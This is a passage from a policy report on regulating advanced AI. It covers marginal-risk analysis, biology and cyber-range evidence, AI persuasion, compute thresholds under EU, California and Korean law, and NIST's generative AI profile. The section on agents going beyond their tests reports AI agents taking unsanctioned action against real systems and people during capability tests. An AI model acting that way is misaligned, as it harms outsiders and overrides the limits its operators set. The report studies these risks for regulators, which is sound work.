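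Existing ways of managing a risk may stop working even if the risk has changed only in degree. The European Systemic Risk Board (2026), an EU body that watches for threats to the financial system, gives an example in a formal warning about cyberattacks. Software flaws are an old problem, and banks test patches for them before installing them. This is manageable while researchers find few serious flaws. If AI models find many in a short time, a bank may have to choose between leaving flaws open and installing patches without proper tests, which could cause an outage.

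### What the model adds

A chatbot that explains how a virus spreads adds little risk if an encyclopaedia explains it just as well. The marginal risk of a model is the risk it adds beyond what people could already do with existing tools. Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024), in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, set out six steps for analysing it. They wrote about models whose parameters anyone can download, but the steps suit other models as well:

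1. Identify the threat, including who would attempt the misuse, how, and with what resources.
2. Establish how large the risk already is without the model.
3. Establish which defences already exist.
4. Look for evidence that the model adds risk, given those defences.
5. Consider how easily defenders could respond to the added risk, including with AI of their own.
6. State the uncertainties and assumptions.

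Kapoor and colleagues checked seven earlier studies of misuse against these steps and found six of them incomplete. Those six could not show on their own that open models had increased the risk to society, though being incomplete did not make them wrong. Some described what a model could produce but did not compare it with what an attacker could get elsewhere.

They then worked through two cases. They judged the marginal risk considerable for sexual images of real people. Photoshop required skill, but a non-expert can easily use an image model that someone else has fine-tuned on pictures of a particular person, and many such models run on a laptop or phone. They judged the marginal risk low for automated searches for software flaws. Attackers had long had access to automated tools, there was no evidence that malicious users had succeeded with open models, and defenders could use the same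 models to find and fix flaws first.

In their judgement on software flaws, Kapoor and colleagues assumed that defenders would keep better access to the best tools and invest in using them, and that better models would not dramatically change the balance between attack and defence. Tests in 2026 have cast serious doubt on the second assumption. Because Kapoor and colleagues stated their assumptions, a reader can tell which part of the analysis to redo. A regulator should therefore treat a finding of low marginal risk as provisional.

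Whether a risk counts as severe or novel also depends on what the model is compared with. If seven successive models each raised an attacker's chance of success by a tenth over the previous model, none would look alarming beside its predecessor, but together they would nearly double the chance. SB 53 contains a simple marginal-risk test that avoids this problem. It excludes risks from information that is publicly accessible in a substantially similar form from "a source other than a foundation model", so a developer cannot excuse its model by pointing to a rival's chatbot. The exclusion also covers only information, so it would not obviously apply to a model that analyzes a user's failed experiment and identifies what went wrong, which no public page could do.

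Marginal-risk analysis alone is not enough to decide whether to restrict a model. Kapoor and colleagues acknowledge that it does not weigh a model's benefits against its risks and covers only known risks. A regulator who requires proof of marginal risk before acting will act late on dangers that researchers have only begun to study.

### Who can reduce the risk

Even when a model greatly increases a severe risk, someone other than its developer may be better able to reduce that risk, as email providers are with phishing. The developer is better able to reduce a risk when doing so depends on the training data, tests before release or control over who gets access. It loses much of that advantage once it publishes the model's parameters.

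*Effective Mitigations for Systemic Risks from General-Purpose AI* (Uuk, Brouwer and colleagues, 2024) reports a survey of 76 experts on 27 measures that developers could take against four risks: disruption of critical sectors; harm to democratic processes; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; and bias and discrimination. Depending on the risk, 62 to 87 per cent agreed that independent audits before release would be effective, and 70 to 91 per cent said the same of incident reporting combined with sharing security information. So most of these experts thought developers could help even with bias. But the survey recorded opinions, respondents were told to assume competent enforcement, and only 7.9 per cent of them came from industry. They were also not asked whether an employer or a hospital could do more than the developer, which legislators need to know.

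The table applies all the tests to six risks. The last column shows where the main duties belong. The entries are judgements that better evidence could change.

| Risk | Severity | New or made worse | What a model adds | Who can best reduce it | Layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Help with biological weapons | Could exceed SB 53's line in one incident | Made worse | Modest for novices in 2025, uncertain since | The developer | Model |
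| Cyberattack | Could exceed SB 53's line in one incident | Made worse | Probably a lot, on 2026 tests | The developer, software makers and likely targets | Both |
| Loss of control | Could exceed SB 53's line, though nobody knows how likely this is | New | Nearly all of the risk | The developer, with some help from whoever runs the agent | Model |
| Synthetic sexual imagery | Grave for each victim, below SB 53's line | Made worse | A considerable amount | The developer, hosting sites and the police | Both |
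| False statements | Trivial or fatal, depending on the setting | Partly new | Fluent errors in large numbers | The developer for the error rate, the deployer for checks | Both |
| Biased hiring | Serious for applicants, spread over many decisions | Made worse if many employers share a model | Uncertain | The employer, with information from the developer | Use |

Synthetic sexual imagery shows why severity cannot be the only reason to regulate models themselves. No single image comes near SB 53's severity threshold, but as Schwab and colleagues point out, the training data and safety tuning determine whether a model can produce sexual imagery of children. The developer is therefore the natural first target of a rule. Rules also need to cover the sites that host specially adapted models and the resulting images, because models that people have already downloaded will remain in circulation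 and only those sites can limit the spread of the adapted models and images.

Both the developer and the organization using the model also need to address false statements. The developer can lower the error rate, but only the user organization, such as a hospital or law firm, knows which answers someone must check. Guidance on generative AI suits false statements better than the duties a legislature would write for weapons.

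Biased hiring is the clearest case for regulating at the use layer, because the employer makes the decision and a regulator can compare how often applicants from each group get interviews. The best argument for involving the developer is that when many employers rely on one model, the same applicant may face the same bias from all of them. Kapoor and colleagues mention such failures, but only as a conjecture. Requiring the developer to disclose what it knows about the model's biases would help address this problem while leaving responsibility with employers.

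### A laboratory trial with novices

The best public evidence on biological risk is a randomised trial by Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*. Large language models (LLMs) do very well on written biology tests, and the trial tested whether they also help novices succeed at laboratory work. Hong and colleagues recruited 153 people around Boston, mostly undergraduates, none of whom had more than two weeks of relevant laboratory experience. They randomly assigned 76 to use the internet without AI and 77 to use the internet plus the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with safety classifiers switched off. For eight weeks in the summer of 2025, participants worked alone on five tasks that together resemble the process of producing a virus from a known genetic sequence. The virus used was harmless, and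 the staff who assessed the samples did not know which group had produced them.

The main measure was completion of the three central tasks. Four people with LLMs completed all three (5.2 per cent), as did five without (6.6 per cent). In cell culture, the task where LLMs seemed to help most, 68.8 per cent succeeded with them and 55.3 per cent without, a difference just short of statistical significance. People with LLMs also got further through the work and were ahead at 21 of the 22 stages that Hong and colleagues tracked.

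Such small numbers cannot rule out a sizeable effect. Hong and colleagues had expected about 19 per cent of the internet group to finish, and far fewer did. They later calculated that, with so few successes, the trial had only a 36 per cent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds. When they pooled all the tasks after the fact, they estimated that LLMs multiplied success at a typical task by about 1.4, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. That range runs from a slight hindrance to more than a doubling, so the trial cannot be cited as proof either that LLMs helped or that they did not.

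The trial also did not simulate an attack. Participants did not have to obtain materials or set up a laboratory, and they did the tasks separately, some in simplified form. They were also beginners. The same model might help a trained biologist much more, because a biologist can recognise a wrong answer and ask a better question.

It is unclear how far the results apply to later models. The participants mostly used models from the first half of 2025, and GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 became available during the trial. The models often gave wrong DNA sequences and recommended wrong materials, which newer models may do less. Beginners also had trouble getting useful answers, and people may have improved at this. But some of the difficulty was in manual skill and observation. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single LLM, and a better text model does not necessarily teach somebody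 to keep cells free of contamination. The finding that test scores can exaggerate practical help is therefore likely to hold for longer than the estimate of how much LLMs help. Hong and colleagues warn against treating their result as a worst case.

Developers' own findings from 2026 concern more capable users. In its June system card for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, Anthropic stated that Mythos 5 without safeguards "can significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors", but judged that the model had not crossed its threshold for novel chemical or biological weapons. These statements are consistent because a model can speed up an expert group's work without enabling the group to invent a new weapon. However, Anthropic both set the threshold and judged whether the model had crossed it, so its conclusion is weaker evidence than an independent trial would be.

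### Simulated networks

The evidence on cyberattacks is more recent and shows more clearly that models are becoming more capable. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests advanced models on cyber ranges, which are simulated computer networks that models try to break into. One range, The Last Ones, simulates a company network of about 20 machines and takes 32 steps to complete. AISI estimated that a human expert would need about 20 hours, The Decoder reported. In April 2026 Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete it, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts. AISI reported that by May a newer version had completed it in 6 of 10 attempts and had also completed a second range, which no model had solved before, in 3 of 10.

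Both networks were small and undefended, so AISI built harder ones. The hardest, Zero Energy, has stronger security and no deliberately planted way in. In December, AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reported that both OpenAI models broke into it in every completed run, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. The typical successful run by GPT-6.2 Astra took 15.4 hours and cost $168, according to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026).

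Help Net Security lists the many caveats AISI attached. The models ran without their cyber safeguards. The network had automatic protection but no security staff, human or AI, to respond to an intrusion. It was small, had no real users, and lacked the cloud services that most organisations depend on. A configuration mistake also gave the models a better starting position than AISI intended. An official at the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), the UK's cyber defence agency, said the result did not prove that AI can reliably compromise any hardened organisation, or that a model could evade a capable security team.

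In other ways, the test may understate the danger. AISI calls its findings "a floor, not a ceiling" in The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026), and more money, better software around the model or a human guide might all improve the results. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities* reports that the NCSC official also thought the simulated network might be more secure than many real ones.

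For a legislator, a larger gap is that a range measures a model's ability, which is only part of marginal risk. AISI did not test how much the models would help a human attacker who already has good tools. But a criminal who could not hire an expert for two days could spend $168 on a model instead, so the added risk is unlikely to be small.

OpenAI's own risk assessments also rose. In February 2026 it treated GPT-5.3-Codex as "High" in cyber capability as a precaution, and in September it designated GPT-6 Astra its first model at the "Critical" level. The AISI result gives some independent support to the "Critical" designation, although OpenAI and AISI measured different things.

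Real attacks are less informative because an attacker's use of AI does not show that the attack would have failed without it. This applies to the recent AI-assisted attacks that the Jakarta Post mentions on the Canadian government, the European Commission and a UK government department.

The European Systemic Risk Board had already concluded in June that frontier models posed a systemic risk to finance. It expected them to help attackers more than defenders in the short to medium term, because defenders have to test their changes and keep services running. Its warning is a supervisor's judgement and reports no new experiment. The most useful part here is its proposed response, which involves AI developers, software makers, banks and public authorities together. The European Central Bank had by then asked the largest banks for action plans by 31 October 2026. Cyber risk belongs in both layers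 because a developer can restrict access to its model but cannot patch a bank's software.

### Persuasion

Harmful manipulation is the hardest of the Code's four risks to measure, because persuasion is also an ordinary part of politics and trade. In *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* (June 2026), Hackenburg and colleagues from AISI and the University of Oxford reported that AI persuaded people more effectively than champion debaters. It was also nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising real-money donations.

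The donations are stronger evidence than the changed questionnaire answers, because donating costs people money. The comparison with skilled humans also addresses marginal risk directly, because a campaign can already hire canvassers to persuade people. The results do not establish that AI can distort the beliefs of a whole population. In an election, people hear from the other side and from their friends, and many ignore messages from strangers. Persuading people is also different from deceiving them, and the Code is concerned with strategic distortion.

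If models' ability to persuade does carry over to real campaigns, its low cost could matter as much as its strength, because one model can hold thousands of conversations at the same time. A developer can test for this ability and watch for coordinated use, but election and consumer authorities still have to decide which kinds of persuasion are unlawful.

### Agents that went beyond their tests

Evidence on loss of control used to come almost entirely from artificial scenarios. In 2026, AISI and two frontier developers each disclosed that AI agents had taken unsanctioned action against real systems or people during capability tests. Schwab and colleagues report nineteen such events across ten runs at AISI. *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (AISI, 2026) describes the institute's case as sustained action against real people, beyond the scope of the task.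 AISI paused its riskiest cyber tests and resumed most of its work around the start of October, after tightening internet access, introducing live monitoring and reconsidering how it designs tests.

These incidents show that capable agents can cross limits their operators meant to set, with consequences outside the laboratory. Whether the agents had aims of their own or would have resisted being stopped is not established, nor is how often an agent doing office work would behave this way, since AISI had set its agents a cyber task and given them internet access to match a real attacker's tools. AISI's remedies were mostly changes to the agents' surroundings, which suggests that whoever runs an agent can prevent some of the harm even if the developer has not changed the model.

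The incidents nevertheless strengthen the case for putting loss of control in the model layer, because they happened during testing. Employment and medical regulators have no role when a developer tests a model that no employer or clinic uses yet. SB 53's definition covers that stage because it includes risks from developing and storing a model as well as deploying it. But its threshold is so high that an agent could attack several real organisations during a test without the harm counting as catastrophic under the law.

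## How a model is brought within the extra layer

A developer needs to know whether a law covers its model before anyone can be sure what the model can do. Legislators have used six kinds of trigger to determine coverage: a written description of the model, the type of output, the amount of training compute, test results, an official decision about a specific model, and the developer's size. Most regimes combine two or more. Training compute is the usual trigger for the most capable models, although even its supporters call it a crude proxy for risk.

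### Descriptions and outputs

The EU AI Act starts by describing a general-purpose AI model as one that "displays significant generality" and can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks, however its developer puts it on the market. This clearly includes a chat model and excludes a spam filter, but it is less clear whether it includes a model that writes software in forty programming languages and does little else. The description can remain usable as technology changes because it does not depend on a particular model size, but developers near the boundary have to guess how a regulator will interpret it.

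Other definitions depend on what a system produces. Wang and colleagues observe that legislators often write them by adding the word "content" to the list of an AI system's possible outputs. Defining AI by its output suits a duty to label synthetic images, but it works badly when the definition and the duties concern different kinds of AI. A New York bill, A6453-B, defined AI by its ability to make predictions, recommendations or decisions, although its provisions on the theft of model parameters were plainly about generative models. Conversely, New Mexico's HB 60 covers systems that generate content but requires disclosure of the "factors in the data" behind an output, a requirement that makes sense for a credit-scoring model but very little sense for a chat model.

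The European Commission's (2025) guidelines on general-purpose models treat a model as probably general-purpose if its developer used more than 10^23 operations (a 1 followed by 23 zeros) to train it and it can generate language, or images or video from text. This is just an indication, so a model above the compute threshold that only transcribes speech could still fall outside the definition because it lacks generality.

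### Counting operations

Regulators count training compute in FLOP, or floating-point operations, which are additions and multiplications of numbers with a decimal point. For a typical language model, two quantities are enough for a good estimate:

C = 6 × N × D

Here C is training compute, N is the number of parameters and D is the number of tokens, the words or pieces of words in the training text. The 6 is the approximate number of arithmetic operations per parameter for each token. The model uses the token to make a prediction, which takes about one multiplication and one addition per parameter. The training program then works backwards from the error to find how to adjust the parameters, which takes about four more operations per parameter.

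Meta trained Llama 3.1 405B, which has 405 billion parameters, on about 15.6 trillion tokens. The estimate is therefore 6 × (4.05 × 10^11) × (1.56 × 10^13), or about 3.8 × 10^25 operations. The table compares this with the main legal thresholds.

| Line | Where it applies | What it does | Llama 3.1 405B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^23 | EU guidelines | Indicates that a model is general-purpose | About 380 times the line |
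| 10^25 | EU AI Act | Creates a presumption of high-impact capabilities, and so of systemic risk | About 3.8 times the line |
| 10^26 | California's SB 53 | Makes a foundation model a "frontier model" | About 38 per cent of the line |
| 10^26 | South Korea's AI Basic Act | Is one of three conditions for safety duties | About 38 per cent of the line |

To reach 10^26 with a model of this size, Meta would have needed about 41 trillion tokens.

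The formula assumes that every parameter is used for every token. Many recent models instead have a "mixture of experts" design, in which each token passes through only some of the parameters, so N should include only the parameters active for each token. A model with a trillion parameters, 50 billion of them active, would need about 4.7 × 10^24 operations to train on the same 15.6 trillion tokens. It would stay under the EU's higher threshold despite having more than twice as many parameters as Meta's model.

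A developer can also estimate training compute from the hardware by multiplying the number of chips by the running time, each chip's maximum speed and the share of that speed it achieves. Heim and Koessler (2024), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, calculate that one Nvidia A100 chip at full speed performs about 1.9 × 10^20 operations in a week. Reaching the EU's threshold of 10^25 operations would therefore take about 53,000 of these chips running for a week, or more than 130,000 if they average 40 per cent of full speed.

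Neither method determines which operations to count. Heim and Koessler wanted to count only pre-training, the long first stage in which a language model learns to predict text, because later fine-tuning usually added only about 1 per cent and developers repeat it so often that measuring again each time would be a burden. A recital of the EU AI Act, by contrast, includes fine-tuning and the generation of synthetic training data. The difference mattered more by 2025, when industry observers cited by Ball and Ramakrishnan put the later stages at 10 to 20 per cent of the total. Heim then co-wrote a study for the Commission, also called *Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025), which recommends counting all computation that directly contributes to the released model's parameters, with specific exceptions.

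Failed work also complicates the counting of compute, because training runs often crash and restart from a saved copy, and developers abandon some experimental branches. *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting* (2025) argues that if developers may leave out repeated computation and discarded branches, they can hide substantial parts of the development process. That is a reasonable argument for counting this work when measuring a company's effort, but counting a branch that contributed nothing to the finished model does little to help a regulator predict what the model can do.

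### From presumption to designation

Under the EU AI Act's *Article 51*, as published by the AI Act Service Desk, a model is presumed to have high-impact capabilities when its compute exceeds 10^25 operations. Appropriate technical tools, including benchmarks, can also establish these capabilities, so compute is only evidence of them.

A developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of meeting the condition or of learning that the model will meet it. Erben and colleagues estimate that a developer usually knows a model will meet the condition one to three weeks before the final pre-training run begins, because using that much hardware requires planning. The Commission could therefore hear of a model before it exists, but would learn little about the model's risks at that stage.

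The developer can rebut the presumption by submitting arguments with its notification that the model, exceptionally, does not present systemic risk because of its specific characteristics. The Commission then accepts or rejects these arguments. According to Technology's Legal Edge, a law blog, the guidelines require them to rest on the model's capabilities. For example, a developer that used 2 × 10^25 operations on an inefficient training run could submit test results far below those of the leading models. Evidence of good content filters would probably not help. Rebuttal should become easier as a model ages and newer models surpass it.

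The Commission can also designate a model below the line, on its own initiative or after an alert from its scientific panel, a group of 60 independent experts according to the European Commission. It must have regard to the criteria in Annex XIII of the Act:

- the number of parameters;
- the quality or size of the training data;
- the training compute, or substitutes for it such as cost, time or energy use;
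- the types of input and output, such as text, images or biological sequences;
- test results, including the model's autonomy, its ability to learn new tasks and the tools it can use;
- its reach in the EU market, which the law presumes to be high once at least 10,000 registered business users have access;
- the number of registered end-users.

*The Case for ESM3 as a General-Purpose AI Model with Systemic Risk* (2026) applies these criteria to ESM3, a model for designing proteins. Training it took about 10^24 operations, a tenth of the EU threshold, but it was among the most advanced models in its field, and Annex XIII expressly mentions biological sequences. The case is weakest on generality, because the Commission can designate only general-purpose models and one that works only with proteins may not qualify. President Biden's 2023 order avoided this problem by setting a separate threshold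 of 10^23 operations for models trained mainly on biological sequence data, which would have covered ESM3.

Designation relies on somebody noticing the model, but it can cover a dangerous model that the compute threshold misses. This is not possible in California or South Korea, where training compute of 10^26 operations is a necessary condition. A dangerous model trained with 5 × 10^25 operations falls outside the duties there, however badly it performs in a safety test.

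### Tests as the trigger

A law could use test performance instead of compute to decide which models it covers. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) defines frontier AI as general-purpose models and systems whose performance is at most a year behind the state of the art on a broad set of benchmarks. This threshold moves with the technology without new legislation. However, whether a developer is covered then depends on what its rivals release, and a high score in mathematics and languages does not show that a model can help with a weapon.

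Tests of dangerous abilities would be a more relevant trigger, but they have to wait until the model exists. Ball and Ramakrishnan add that this trigger would give developers another reason not to look for worrying results, although the public depends on developers for most of what it knows about these abilities. Mandatory tests by outsiders would reduce this incentive, but the law would then need another trigger to decide whose models to test.

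The US government's 2026 scheme for "covered frontier models" uses classified cyber benchmarks. Secrecy makes it harder to train a model to the test, but it also prevents developers from fully checking whether their models are covered. ARI (2026), an advocacy group that wants legislation on frontier AI, claims that the Trump administration is regularly preventing releases on "unspecified criteria". If the claim is accurate, developers cannot tell what would lead the government to block a release, even though the scheme is formally voluntary.

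### Conditions beyond compute

South Korea's AI Basic Act, in force since January 2026, adds two conditions to its compute threshold of 10^26 operations. The system must use the most advanced AI technology of its time, and its risks must be capable of broadly and seriously affecting people's lives, physical safety or fundamental rights. A developer above the threshold can still argue that its system is outdated or harmless. The conditions keep the rule from covering ordinary models as computing gets cheaper, but they reintroduce the vagueness that a numerical threshold was meant to avoid.

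US states have instead added a test of the developer's size. A high compute threshold already tends to single out wealthy developers, because training at that scale is expensive. In 2024 Heim and Koessler estimated, using optimistic rental prices, that the hardware for a final training run cost about $7 million at 10^25 operations and $70 million at 10^26. But the computing a dollar buys from AI chips was doubling about every 2.1 years, so any fixed threshold gradually reaches smaller firms. California's failed 2024 bill, SB 1047, addressed this by also requiring that a model's training compute cost at least $100 million for the model to be covered.

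Under SB 53, anyone who trains a model with more than 10^26 operations is a "frontier developer" with some duties, but the heaviest duties, such as publishing a safety framework, apply only to developers whose revenue, including that of their affiliates, exceeded $500 million in the previous calendar year. New York's RAISE Act, as amended in 2026, uses the same revenue threshold. Utah's HB 286 would also have combined a threshold of 10^26 operations with one of $500 million in revenue, according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026). The bill failed in the state Senate after the White House objected. The FRONTIER Act, a bill in the US House of Representatives, also uses a threshold of 10^26 operations.

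Revenue is easy to audit and indicates which companies can afford a compliance department, but it does not measure danger and can miss a company funded by investment. A start-up that raises $3 billion and trains one of the best models in the world before selling anything would escape the heaviest duties in California. A company in its first year of very fast growth would also escape them, because the test uses past revenue.

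### How the compute line breaks

Developers keep finding ways to get the same ability from less computation. If the compute needed for an ability falls threefold a year, it falls about tenfold in 2.1 years. An ability that took 10^26 operations at the start of 2026 would then take 10^25 early in 2028 and 10^24 in the spring of 2030, a hundredth of the compute at which California's law begins to apply. When Heim and Koessler wrote, the compute used in the largest training runs was growing about fourfold a year, or tenfold in 1.7 years. A fixed compute threshold therefore covers more and more models that are no longer near the frontier, and it misses small new models that can do what worried legislators when they chose the number.

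Distillation can speed this up. A developer trains a small "student" model on the outputs of a large "teacher", and the student acquires much of the teacher's skill. Suppose the student has 20 billion parameters and trains on 5 trillion tokens, which takes 6 × 10^23 operations. If the teacher has 500 billion active parameters and wrote all of the text, at about two operations per parameter per token, generating it took another 5 × 10^24 operations, and the total is still below 10^25. If the rule also counts the teacher's own training, and that took 10^26 operations, the student exceeds every threshold in the table. *Practical Principles* recommends counting the teacher. That works inside one company, but a developer who collects answers from a rival's chatbot usually doesn't know how much compute went into it.

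Another difficulty is that no rule for counting training compute can capture the compute a model uses when it runs. OpenAI's o1, released in September 2024, works through a problem at length before it answers. A model with 405 billion parameters uses about 8 × 10^13 operations to write a 100-token answer, and a hundred times more if it first writes 10,000 tokens of reasoning. With the extra reasoning, the same model often gives a better answer. Ball and Ramakrishnan point to the smaller o1-mini, which beat many frontier models at coding and mathematics although it was almost certainly below SB 1047's threshold.

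*Beyond Training* (2026) compared the existing threshold regimes and found that none attaches a duty to compute used after training. It also cites work by Pistillo and Villalobos on four ways to reach frontier abilities while staying below a training threshold: fine-tuning a smaller model, reusing parts of existing models, expanding a model, and using unusually large amounts of compute when it runs. The EU partly covers the last of these, but only for models already in the systemic-risk tier. Under the Code of Practice, risk assessments for those models should take account of the computing resources available when the model runs.

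Caputo (2025) concluded more broadly that rules built on pre-training would lose their basis because this way of improving models was coming to an end. This conclusion applies most strongly to Heim and Koessler's original definition of training compute. A count that includes reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and receives rewards for success, would still cover much of the newer work. But it would predict ability less reliably, because the evidence linking compute to performance comes mainly from pre-training.

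Outsiders can rarely check developers' compute figures. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) finds that all the regimes it examined rely on self-reporting by developers. Heim and Koessler list external verification among the advantages of compute, since a cloud provider can see how many chips a customer used without seeing the model. But a developer with its own data centre has no such provider. Erben and colleagues propose that developers report both parameter-based and hardware-based estimates so that regulators can look for inconsistencies. They also propose that regulators investigate models that perform suspiciously well for their declared compute, and that whistleblowers have protected channels. Finding an undeclared training run is harder, and they doubt that comprehensive checks are feasible without new laws or international agreements.

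### Compute as a first filter

Heim and Koessler accept much of this criticism. Compute correlates imperfectly with a model's prediction error, prediction error with ability, and ability with risk, so compute correlates only weakly with risk. They still defend using compute, but argue that regulators should use it only to choose which models to examine, and should then use tests to decide which safeguards each model needs.

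They think compute has six features that make it useful for this limited job: it roughly tracks risk, is easy to measure, is hard to reduce without making the model worse, is available before training starts, can be verified by outsiders and rises with the developer's budget. Test results are closer to what matters, but both they and user numbers come too late to serve as an early warning. Regulators in other fields use similar thresholds. The US Environmental Protection Agency first checks whether a contaminant exceeds a set concentration and only then studies the ecological risk. EU law requires the largest online platforms to assess systemic risks once they have 45 million monthly users in the EU.

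The defence works well for models that the threshold catches unnecessarily, because a later assessment can release them, but less well for models it misses, which get no second look unless someone designates them. In the EU, the presumption also triggers duties to reduce risks and secure the model, in addition to closer scrutiny. Heim and Koessler accept some precautionary duties of this kind if regulators can lift them later, so it matters greatly whether providers can rebut the presumption quickly in practice.

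Their claim that compute is hard to evade has held up least well. They expected the link between training compute and risk to weaken only gradually, but OpenAI released o1 a few months later. Erben and colleagues wrote in 2025 that the correlation between pre-training compute and capabilities had weakened. They still preferred compute to the alternatives, but recommended it only for identifying the 10 to 20 most advanced models, and no longer for tracking a fixed level of ability over time.

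### How many models cross, and the EU's unchanged line

The experts who chaired the drafting of the Code's safety chapter assumed that only about 5 to 15 companies would have systemic-risk duties. In their July 2025 statement, which the Future of Life Institute reproduces, they warned of estimates that hundreds of models would pass 10^25 within a few years. The best-known forecast, Kumar and Manning's *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025), estimates that between 103 and 306 models will exceed 10^25 by the end of 2028, and between 45 and 148 will exceed 10^26. A threshold of one-tenth of the largest training run so far would catch a steadier number, about 14 to 16 new models a year.

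These forecasts are hard to check because many developers do not publish their compute. Epoch AI, a research organisation that estimates it from public information, had identified more than 30 models above 10^25 by June 2025. In April 2026, a blog post by Tech Jack Solutions, a compliance vendor, cited only 12 "notable" models from Epoch AI's database, which cannot be a complete count if the earlier figure was right. Bertuzzi (2026) reported in the same month, in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*, that tens of models were expected to pass the threshold in the following months. Fewer developers had reached 10^26. At the end of July, Schwab and colleagues used outside estimates to place Mistral AI in France and Cohere in Canada below it.

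Article 51 empowers the Commission, and where necessary requires it, to amend the threshold through a delegated act, a form of secondary law that the Parliament or the Council can block. Erben and colleagues recommended raising the threshold to 10^26 and reviewing it twice a year, because 10^25 would catch too many earlier-generation models that probably pose no systemic risk. Llama 3.1 405B would then no longer fall under the automatic presumption. They also suggested a threshold that moves with the largest known training run, for example a tenth of its compute.

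According to LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026), an internal Commission note in February 2026 listed a review of the compute threshold among the year's priorities and gave lower priority to work on the criteria for systemic risk. Bertuzzi reported that by April experts and several EU governments had urged an update, but the Commission had not committed to one. The amendments of July 2026 postponed many duties for high-risk uses but kept the rules for general-purpose models on schedule, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). The official text of 27 July still sets the threshold at 10^25 floating-point operations.

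The case for raising the threshold is strong if the AI Office has only enough staff to examine a few models properly. It is weaker if the aim is to track a dangerous ability as it spreads, since efficiency gains would then justify a lower threshold. A higher threshold combined with active use of designation could serve both aims, but the Commission would have to find more of the models itself.

### Regulating companies instead

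Ball and Ramakrishnan would apply the rules by developer instead of by model. Their sample law covers any developer that spent more than $1 billion on advanced AI research and development in the previous calendar year, or plans to in the current one. They choose spending because the companies at the frontier change more slowly than the models do, and because legislators without technical training can understand a budget more easily than a training method.

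The approach also covers risks that do not come from any single model. A company may fail to protect an important algorithmic secret, fail to vet an employee who sabotages its safety systems, or run hundreds of small models together as one powerful system. The regulator does not have to decide when an update becomes a new model. A covered company could instead report at regular intervals on major new abilities in anything it is training, storing or running, and report separately before any decision likely to bring a large gain in ability.

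One objection is that a company could split its research among subsidiaries to keep each below $1 billion. Ball and Ramakrishnan reply that banking, labour and bankruptcy law already treat businesses under common control as one, and that evasion would be conspicuous among the five to ten US firms at the frontier. This is convincing for large groups. Classifying the expenses may be harder, because the sample law counts only research aimed at models with broad abilities comparable to human cognition, so the spending test still depends on a vague description of a model.

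They take more seriously the objection that dangerous abilities may spread to developers with smaller budgets. A company that distils a leading model might match last year's best models for far less than $1 billion. If such a model can help someone make a biological weapon, a rule for large companies will miss it. They answer that the largest developers would still create distinctive risks and need their own regime, but admit that they have no very good answer for the rest. They put more weight on making critical infrastructure resilient, because strict controls on possessing powerful models would threaten personal liberty and might not work without international coordination.

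Ball and Ramakrishnan also describe, as a possible intermediate step, a hybrid in which training one model above 10^26 operations brings the whole company under the rules. California's SB 53, adopted two months after their paper appeared, comes close to this. Training compute determines which developers the law covers, revenue determines how heavy their duties are, and some of those duties concern how a company manages risk across its models. But a company that reaches the frontier without training a model above 10^26 operations is still not covered, however much it spends.

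## What guidance for generative AI asks

Guidance for generative AI usually has no compute threshold, because a threshold would cover only the largest models, and much smaller ones can also invent a court judgment or imitate a voice. In the United States and Singapore, the guidance is mainly voluntary advice on how organisations should manage risk. The EU and China also have binding rules on marking AI-generated content.

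### NIST's framework and its profile

NIST released a general framework for managing AI risk in January 2023. Any organisation that builds or uses AI can follow it, and it divides the work into four functions:

- **Govern:** set policies, assign responsibilities and decide how much risk to accept.
- **Map:** establish what the system is for, where people will use it and what could go wrong.
- **Measure:** test for those risks and track them.
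- **Manage:** reduce, transfer, avoid or accept each risk, and respond when something fails.

Each function contains subcategories written as outcomes, and the organisation chooses how to achieve them. Under Measure 2.5, for example, an organisation should demonstrate that a system is valid and reliable before deploying it.

A profile applies the framework to one technology or sector. NIST's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework* (2024), better known by its subtitle as the Generative AI Profile, does this for generative models. President Biden's 2023 executive order required it. It covers twelve risks that generative AI creates or makes worse:

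1. Easier access to information or design skills for chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons.
2. Confabulation, which means false content stated with confidence.
3. Dangerous, violent or hateful content.
4. Leaks or misuse of personal data.
5. Environmental damage from the computing involved.
6. Harmful bias, and outputs that are too uniform.
7. Poor interaction between people and AI, such as excessive trust or emotional dependence.
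8. Damage to information integrity, including large-scale disinformation.
9. Cyberattacks carried out with AI or directed at it.
10. Infringement of copyright and other intellectual property.
11. Obscene or abusive content, including child sexual abuse material.
12. Components from suppliers that nobody has properly checked.

NIST listed only risks for which it saw empirical evidence in mid-2024 and left out speculative risks from future systems. Its list therefore omits loss of control, which the EU's code for the most advanced models covers. The reliance on evidence available in mid-2024 also dates some of the content. For example, NIST cited research that found language models gave minimal help with biological attacks beyond what a search engine offers, but that research concerned the models of the time.

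### One risk through the whole chain

For each subcategory it covers, the profile lists suggested actions, and each action carries tags for the risks it addresses. Confabulation shows how this works. A language model produces likely text, which is not always true. NIST gives the example of a model that summarises patient records and misleads a doctor into a wrong diagnosis. A hospital that wanted to prevent this could follow the profile in these steps:

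1. Under Govern 1.3, which concerns how much risk management a system needs, the hospital sets minimum performance thresholds and checks them before it approves the model.
2. Under Measure 2.5, it verifies the sources and citations in the model's output, both before release and afterwards.
3. Under Manage 4.3, it records errors and near misses.
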